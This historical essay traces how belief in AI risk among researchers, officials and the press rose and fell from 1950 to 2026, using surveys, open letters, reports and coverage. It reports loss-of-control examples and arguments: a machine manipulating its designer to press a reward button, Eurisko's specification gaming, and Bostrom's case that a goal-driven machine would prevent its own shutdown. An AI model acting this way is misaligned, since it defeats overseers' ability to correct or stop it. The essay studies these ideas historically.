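# How belief in AI risk among experts, officials and the press has risen and fallen, from 1950 to 2026

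## What does it mean to say that belief in AI risk rises or falls?

AI risk is the danger of large-scale and possibly irreversible harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all through people losing control of it. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised it in the first decades of electronic computers. Since then, researchers, governments and newspapers have several times lost interest in the danger and returned to it, most recently in September 2026.

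The worry is that engineers will build a system more capable than people, that it will pursue aims nobody intended, and that by the time anyone notices, nobody will be able to correct it or switch it off. Developers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it line by line. They train it by rewarding some outputs over others, and what it learns may differ from what they meant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes a small case in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program went to the old spot instead. That error was harmless, but the same kind of error would matter a great deal in a system able to carry out long plans, conceal its actions and block attempts to stop it.

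Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine control and tend to do so, and people would have to deploy it where it had enough access to do damage. Experts disagree about each condition. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

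Extinction is one kind of existential risk, a category that also includes any similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The worst scenarios usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

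News coverage of AI also features several harms other than loss of control. In misuse, the system does what a fraudster, terrorist or other malicious user wants. Job loss requires no malfunction, since it can follow from AI doing good work cheaply. Bias is a pattern of worse results for some groups of people, and misinformation is false or misleading content, whoever or whatever produced it. These categories overlap somewhat with loss of control. Someone could deliberately direct an AI system to escape control, and Bengio and colleagues also recognise a "passive" kind of loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system seizing it. The distinction still matters for tracking opinion, because a government can grow more anxious about deepfakes while it loses interest in loss of control, and a general tally of "AI fears" would show no change.

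### Belief, statement, attention and policy

A claim that "belief in AI risk is rising" may refer to any of four things. Belief proper is what people privately think and would say anonymously. Statement is what they are willing to say in public under their own names. Attention is how much the subject comes up in newspapers, hearings and conversation. Policy is what governments do about it through laws, budgets, orders and institutions.

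A hypothetical country has a hundred AI researchers, each of whom privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. In the first year, saying so publicly is bad for a career, so only two of them do. The newspapers run five articles on the subject and the government does nothing. In the second year, a famous professor resigns to warn the public, sixty colleagues sign her letter, the newspapers run five hundred articles and the government opens a safety office. In the third year, a new government that has promised growth closes the office, the newspapers turn to a corruption trial, and researchers who need grants go quiet. A historian working from the letters, newspapers and laws would conclude that belief in AI risk had risen and then fallen, although a confidential poll would have found the same 10 percent estimate every year.

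This may have happened in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help them do so. In an interview for The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, a US non-profit, described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. If he was right, part of that year's swing reflected greater candour rather than a change in opinion. Hendrycks is not neutral, since a campaigner benefits from the idea that many more people secretly agree with him, but his account is at least consistent with the number of senior people who signed.

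Policy can also lag behind belief inside government. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) confidentially surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former US officials, between April and July 2026. Among those who both estimated the risk of catastrophe and said what level they would accept, 61 percent gave an estimate at or above that level. In the foreword, a retired Air Force general and the head of the think tank that ran the survey described a "gap between judgment and action" and treated it as the most important result. American law was a poor guide to what these officials believed.

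### What counts as evidence

Surveys come closest to measuring private belief, especially when respondents know their names won't be published. Müller and Bostrom ran an early survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), to find out how opinion was distributed, because some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or thought it was science fiction.

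The main weakness of surveys is that the results depend so much on who replies and exactly which question they answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The AI researchers' median answer had been 5 percent, while the audience's median, before the event began, was in the band from 40 to 60 percent. Two years of AI progress and the new wording may explain some of that difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample. The national security survey has a milder form of the same problem. More than 93 percent of its respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

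A median can also move without anyone changing their mind. If a field doubles in size and the newcomers worry less than the existing members, the median falls. The best safeguard is to survey the same people repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with a standing panel of experts. Even then, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1 percent chance by 2050 to an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity if progress is slow, 5 percent if progress is rapid, and 62 percent to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A headline could call any of these figures "the experts' estimate of AI risk". A precise figure may also be little more than intuition. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which today's AI rests, puts the chance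 of doom at 10 to 20 percent, yet he told CNN that people who offer such numbers are only reporting a "gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The evidence is firmer for public statements, because open letters have names, dates and a fixed text. The organisers of the 2023 statement checked signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so there is little doubt that these people endorsed these words. The signatories kept the statement to 22 words, the Columbia Journalism Review explained, because they did not necessarily share a view of what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both sign the same sentence. A signature also doesn't show why someone signed, which matters when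 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, warn about a technology they are building. Nor does a list of names show whether people who didn't sign disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw the request.

Scholars measure attention by counting articles. Counting is easy and can reach back decades, but it doesn't measure how many articles about AI express fear, and memory is a poor guide to that share. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls TIME's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and a flood of doomsday stories around it. Yet *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which analysed three leading US dailies, found a cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses and present effects than in speculative futures. Both accounts can be accurate, since people remember a striking cover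 more easily than routine stories about office software. Studies also disagree about tone. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, several studies suggest that coverage as a whole follows the industry's lead. The research in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, on one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, found more criticism than scholars had assumed. The choice of newspapers probably accounts for some of that disagreement.

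Governments leave the best written record, in speeches, summit declarations, orders, bills and laws. Its weakness is that officials can say they are worried without having to do much about it. By September 2026 the White House had asked leading developers to hand over new systems for testing up to 30 days before release, as Israel Hayom (2026) reported, but compliance was voluntary and the details were not public. Members of Congress had also introduced numerous bills, though bills aren't binding until they pass. Actions are stronger evidence of belief, but their motives are often mixed. When the US government used export controls in June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, it may have feared the models, foreign rivals or both.

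The scope of official documents can also change for administrative reasons, which makes them harder to compare over time. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition leaves them out, partly to complement a new United Nations panel. A researcher who counted words in the two editions might conclude that governments had stopped caring about bias and started caring about loss of control, when much of the change came from dividing the work with the panel.

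### Why researchers, officials and the press need separate histories

The people whose opinions matter most here are elites, in the neutral sense of people whose views carry unusual weight in decisions: senior researchers, company heads, elected and appointed officials, and leading journalists. Their views should not be averaged into a single "elite opinion", because each group responds to different pressures. Researchers have to keep the respect of colleagues and the support of funders. Officials face voters, rival states and immediate crises, while journalists need something new to report. The same event may therefore change one group's views within days and leave another's unchanged.

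A single average of belief in AI risk across officials, researchers and reporters would be close to meaningless, because officials alone disagree with one another. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, growing numbers of US lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials dismissed the warnings that same week. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members demanded action while congressional leaders appeared to be in no hurry. One senior Democrat told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*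 (2026), an opinion piece hostile to alarm about AI, the journalist Klippenstein contrasted the extinction talk in the press with the views of the intelligence agencies, which in his reading see AI as a magnifier of existing threats.

A single warning can also be counted three times. If a researcher issues a warning, a senator repeats it at a hearing and a newspaper covers the hearing, this can be recorded as concern among experts, officials and the press, although only the researcher may have formed a view. Tracking the groups separately is also the only way to find out which changed its view first, and so whether journalists were leading opinion or passing it on.

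An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it collapse after unmet promises. Fear of AI has tended to fade in these periods too, which is unsurprising because people have less reason to fear machines that do not work.

| Period | Researchers | Officials | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1960s | A few founders warn; most are optimistic | Pay for research and give the warnings little thought | Marvels at "electronic brains" |
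| 1970s to 1990s | Live through AI winters; warnings are rare | Cut funding and restore it; loss of control is not an issue | Follows the booms and busts |
| 2000 to 2022 | A minority worries; most resist | Attend mainly to other harms | Takes notice when famous people speak |
| 2023 | Leading names warn of extinction | Take up the warning at a summit | Puts extinction on its covers |
| 2024 to 2025 | Remain divided | Turn towards growth and competition | Gives more room to other AI stories |
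| 2026 | Company insiders raise the alarm | Split between alarm and dismissal | Returns to extinction |

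## Why did the first warnings, from Turing to the 1970s, fail to last?

The first people to warn about thinking machines believed that engineers would succeed in building them. Turing (1951) argued in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, that such machines would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He took this idea from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian satire, but gave no date for the takeover and proposed no remedy. Turing also expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs.

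### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people might lose control of machines, but his own alarm came and went. In a 1949 essay that Vice quotes, he warned that every degree of independence people gave a learning machine was a degree of possible defiance. By 1952 he saw no great harm in computers, according to the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, partly because he thought they would always be far simpler than brains. In December 1959 he lectured on the dangers to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and a newspaper ran the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces.

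Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the version of the lecture published in *Science*, by attacking the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that learned from past games and could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

Wiener argued that a machine could escape human control without being cleverer than people, as long as it was faster. People can correct a machine only when they understand what it is doing, and by then it may have finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory would do what the owner had specified, which was different from what he wanted. Wiener advised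 people to be quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one they really desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener conceded that the brain was still far better than any machine at higher reasoning. But he thought the danger would grow as machines improved, because people wanted them to be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and no machine could be both.

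Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in Science that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer set.

This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will develop hostile intentions of its own. It does not address the problem of speed or the bottle factory, which could ruin its owner without having a will of its own. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are close to what worried Wiener, because a programmer can write a rule without foreseeing everything that follows from it. Samuel's own program also weakened his case. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, observed that it had come to play far better than Samuel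 did, which helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel could fairly have answered that the program had surpassed his skill without departing from his aim, which was to win at checkers. In 1960, neither Wiener nor anyone else had an example of a machine that had done serious harm by pursuing the wrong aim.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he described Wiener's later view as an "almost paranoid obsession". The business press was similarly reassuring. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, a Fortune article, Burck (1964) explained that a computer's conclusions follow logically from the data and program it receives.

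### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, made a different argument in 1965. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
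4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023).

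The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth doesn't, even though Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. A machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to design something much better than itself, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could level off. The argument also doesn't show that the machine would be dangerous. Good raised the danger only through his condition that the machine be docile, and he gave no method for meeting that condition. He also didn't want anyone to slow down. He wrote in the same article that human survival depends on building such a machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

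### Promise and fear in the same forecasts

Good moved his predicted dates later over time. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early AI forecasts to their original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy. By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

The founders of AI research made similar forecasts, but as promises rather than warnings. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the second forecast is milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of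 creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. These forecasts gave anyone who believed them reason to take Wiener and Good seriously, but people who found them absurd could dismiss the warnings along with the promises.

The most famous forecast of the period may have been invented. In 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. According to the quotation, the machine would educate itself to genius level within months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article,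 said that many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey had the skills to explore the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

So the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed, though his denial doesn't show that he was cautious. He later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take four to four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, while the 1967 forecast is in Minsky's own book.

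### What computer scientists told Michie in 1972

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

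Nearly half of the respondents to Michie's poll thought the risk substantial or worse, at a time when hardly any of their colleagues were saying so in public. The result should be read with care, because Michie did not say how many people answered the question. The word "ultimate" also sets no date, so someone could call the risk substantial while expecting it to arrive in the 22nd century. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that the article explains little about the poll's methods.

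The same people expected human-level AI later than the famous forecasts suggest. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median at 50 years, further off than in almost every later survey, though respondents had only about five answers to choose from. She also noted that predictions made in public tend to be more optimistic, which would explain why the 1960s look so much more confident in the quotations than in the only poll.

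### How disappointment discredited both

By then governments were cutting funding for AI. In 1966 a US advisory committee, ALPAC, had reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the government in a 1973 report. He wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical uses instead of robots, and singled out Michie's work for criticism. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

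Neither report refuted Wiener or Good. Wiener had asked what happens when a fast machine has the wrong purpose, and Good had asked what follows if someone builds an ultraintelligent one. Both questions remained open after researchers failed to translate Russian on schedule. But Good, like Simon and Minsky, had put a date on his prediction, and a machine that could not reliably translate a paragraph did not look like a threat to humanity.

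The reports also gave researchers a reason to avoid the subject. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men, most of them AI researchers, met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The group listed dangers such as loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for "political megalomaniacs" and cut-throat international competition. They then signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but made no commitments.

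McCarthy, who attended, thought it was too early to speculate. But he had told Michie beforehand that a machine programmed to make its designer press a reward button might do so more easily by controlling him than by pleasing him. He thought such work was still too primitive to be dangerous, and he expected that policy could wait because intelligent machines would help people compare policies.

Powell calls the claim that 1972 was "too early" disingenuous, and blames threats to funding as well as the researchers' faith in their own work. In April 1971 Michie planned a meeting entirely about threats from AI. By the time it took place, he knew that Lighthill's report was likely to cost him money, and the agenda had grown to include AI's benefits. The timing fits Powell's account, but it proves little about the other researchers, and McCarthy's optimism seems to have been sincere. Michie was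 the only senior researcher willing to keep organising. He tried to hold a second meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants.

Historians disagree about how bad the 1970s were for AI research as a whole. The first AI winter is usually dated to about 1973. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, disputes this, arguing that the AI community grew steadily through the decade. It cites membership of the main US computing society's AI group, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, which British researchers certainly lost, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

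The next boom, in expert systems, came with much smaller promises. These programs applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks, and one that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers, and American firms formed a research consortium in response. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was about useful products and had little to do with human-level AI, so it did little to revive the fear of a takeover. When the bubble burst, a two-decade slump followed, which Communications of the ACM considers the real AI winter.

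### The worries that lasted

Other worries about computers survived these disappointments because they did not depend on machines becoming intelligent. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, attacked his colleagues in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as an "artificial intelligentsia" that never questioned its effect on humanity. He feared that people would hand over decisions that call for human judgement. They only have to trust a machine to do so, and a stupid machine may do more harm with those decisions than a clever one. Michie, despite his own efforts, called the book "demagogy".

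Military computing was a concern for a similar reason. In 1960 Wiener thought that push-button war probably already included automatic systems that could not learn, so the danger did not depend on better AI. Michie's article described another danger that did not require superintelligence, a loss of control in which city dwellers come to depend on networks for police, banking and electricity that nobody can fully understand or control.

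Concern about jobs had the advantage of organised support from unions, whose members could see machines replacing them on production lines. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) recounts that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Economists and officials, meanwhile, argued over whether automation or weak demand was causing unemployment.

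The worry only partly moved to these subjects, then, because Turing had already mentioned jobs in 1951 and Wiener had already written about war. Both concerns outlasted the fear of a takeover. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988), an introduction to the field's social problems, discussed four issues, including work, privacy and decision-making.

### Did the winters make human-level AI disreputable?

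Many people in the field believe that the AI winters taught researchers to treat talk of human-level AI as disreputable. Some evidence supports this. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. During the expert-systems boom, some older researchers warned younger ones against overclaiming.

The chronology fits this explanation less well. Samuel dismissed the danger in 1960, when the field was young and confident. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that AI had "always been on the border of respectability", which suggests that the embarrassment predated the cuts. The Lighthill report did not silence everyone, either. In May 1973, with US military funding for AI in question, McCarthy still maintained in his memorandum *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973) that machines would ultimately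 perform any intellectual task that humans can, faster and more reliably. That year the field's international conference gave three sessions to funding, applications and social impact, which *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973) called a "timely burst of attention".

The main thing researchers gave up was predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Learning how hard the problem was gave them a good reason to stop, unrelated to their reputations. A historian would need to know what they thought in private to tell the effect of that lesson from the effect of stigma, and Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between Michie's and one in 2005. The case for stigma is stronger after the expert-systems crash, when researchers continued much the same work under other names.

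Good's argument survived outside the field. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist better known for his science fiction, used it to warn of the "physical extinction of the human race", as Burden and colleagues recount.

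## How did the worry return between 2000 and 2022, and why did most AI researchers resist it?

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the large computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry back to a wide audience, although he did not work on AI and it was only one of his fears. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article for Wired magazine, warned that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could all produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ or a self-copying robot could keep multiplying, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make one.

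Joy's argument about intelligent machines rested mostly on hardware, and he said little about how anyone would write the software. He had never felt that he was building anything intelligent in his own work on software and chips. But progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that might be enough to build an intelligent robot, and that it would then be a small step to a robot that could make evolved copies of itself.

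Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. His precedent was the United States giving up biological weapons. He admitted that inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories on a scale nobody had attempted. Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed that self-replication was a serious problem but accused technological prophets of tunnel vision for overlooking how societies shape technologies as they develop.

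No government took up relinquishment, although Joy was well placed to be heard. Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had co-chaired the President's advisory committee on information technology and was now explaining his fears on CNN.

### The worry finds a home outside the field

Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of AI. He then came to fear that a superintelligent system might be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute was working on how to manage that danger. It was still tiny in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

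The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper, had better luck with funding. In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's researchers, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years it had only three salaried research staff besides Bostrom, and that they sometimes had to work on less relevant subjects to bring in money. The first big project was about the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a main subject only around 2011. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012, with the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees, among its founders.

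Yudkowsky and Bostrom both came out of transhumanism, a movement of people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) argues that AI researchers had left the subject open to such outsiders. After the AI winters, researchers concentrated on narrow tasks such as vision and speech, and stopped asking what would happen if they built a mind. The outsiders kept asking, but their association with the question hurt its reputation among scientists. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics stayed away for fear of looking like them.

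### What 25 AI researchers concluded in 2009

In 2008 the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had known I. J. Good as a funny man with many "partly baked ideas". He was struck that people outside the field now treated Good's paper on the intelligence explosion as a kind of Bible. He thought researchers should ask whether they could prepare for a bad outcome, even one they considered crazy.

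AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni. Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel did not include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks would soon transform the field. After months of discussion by email and phone, most members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

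*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel preferred to focus on nearer problems: privacy, criminals' use of AI, legal liability for machines' mistakes, and machines that appear to have feelings. But it favoured more research on checking how complex systems will behave. The group on loss of control also suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

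Some panellists also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more carefully, because technical work would help them understand how likely it was. The panel was ready to reassure the public about one even though some of its members thought nobody had properly studied its probability.

The report is good evidence of what prominent researchers were willing to say together in 2009, but it is not a poll, and it understates at least one sharp disagreement. Selman recalled the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, thought it would be hubris to claim 99 percent confidence that people were safe for fifty years. He also told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines could out-think people within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually, according to Fortnow's blog post *The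 Singularity* (2009). Fortnow believed machines would never do so, because people "are more than Turing machines".

Newspaper readers got a different impression. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened by describing researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by their own progress and were debating limits on research. Further down, it reported that the group had generally discounted superintelligence and was more concerned about crime, jobs and autonomous weapons. Mitchell told the newspaper that the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about the collection of personal data. Fortnow thought the article read like bad science fiction.

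### Deep learning, Bostrom's book and the famous names

Three years later, a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The method, deep learning, uses networks with many layers to find patterns in huge quantities of data. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back on the panel about five years afterward, Selman reported a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed it mainly to machines at last beginning to see and hear. The core ideas dated from the 1980s and had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, which Selman took as support for the view that hardware was the main obstacle, roughly as Joy had assumed. Selman added that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks, which casts doubt on the panel's ability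 to judge what was remote.

Bostrom, meanwhile, had begun a book about existential risks, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a separate book. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and was a bestseller. Its central argument is that a machine with almost any goal will do better at it by gathering resources, inventing technology and making sure that nobody can switch it off. The machine needs no malice or feelings to pursue these "instrumental goals". The owner of Wiener's bottle factory was ruined because he noticed the mistake too late, but Bostrom's machine has a reason to stop its owner from correcting a mistake even if he notices it in time.

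Khatchadourian illustrates the idea with Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game over ten thousand matches. It won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. Nobody had programmed it to value the crews, and the following year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships.

Bostrom also worried that making a superintelligence safe might take longer than building one, and that there might be little warning. The brains of a "village idiot" and a genius are almost identical, so engineers could take decades to match the first and then pass the second very quickly. Much of his argument depends on assumptions that nobody could test in 2014, especially that an advanced machine would hold rigidly to one final goal. Bostrom wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, although he didn't know which.

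Bostrom's book came out during a run of celebrity warnings. The physicist Stephen Hawking published an article with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark in the spring of 2014, and that October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Bill Gates wondered why some people weren't concerned. Hawking, Musk and Gates attracted press attention, but none of them was an AI researcher. Russell mattered most to the field because he had co-written its standard textbook. He had begun speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, before the book came out.

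### What the 2015 letter asked for

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and their critics together in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting produced an open letter, which the institute published on 12 January with more than 150 initial signatories.

The letter was mild, and its signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. They praised AI's potential to help eradicate disease and poverty and asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". An accompanying twelve-page document set out the research in four parts: checking that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is the right one, protecting the system from attack, and keeping the ability to correct it after deployment. The document also covered driverless cars,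 autonomous weapons, privacy and jobs, and included a passage on superintelligence taken from Horvitz.

That breadth is why so many people could sign. Tegmark wanted common ground between those who feared extinction and those, like Etzioni, who thought one-sided coverage was damaging the field's reputation.

Some newspapers described the letter accurately. The Guardian reported in its headline that experts were calling for research to avoid "pitfalls". But the BBC's headline, "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", was close to the opposite of what they had signed. Wired announced that AI had arrived and "really worries the world's brightest minds". By February, Bloomberg was reporting that researchers didn't think Musk was right. In May, The New York Times covered a robotics contest in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015), though despite its headline the article began with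 the fears of Musk, Hawking and Gates.

The letter did have one practical result. Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and academics applied for it instead of laughing.

### The case against worrying

Andrew Ng, who then ran AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted dismissal in 2015. He said he didn't worry about evil superintelligence for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the problem is very far away, and that people can't do anything useful about it until they know what such an AI would look like. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had once written a short paper on the problem and decided that it was too remote to think about productively. In 2016 he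 polled leading researchers to show how few expected superintelligence soon.

Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Companies were spending billions of dollars to reach human-level AI, he argued, so considering its consequences was part of the project. He answered the claim that human-level AI was far off with an example from 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

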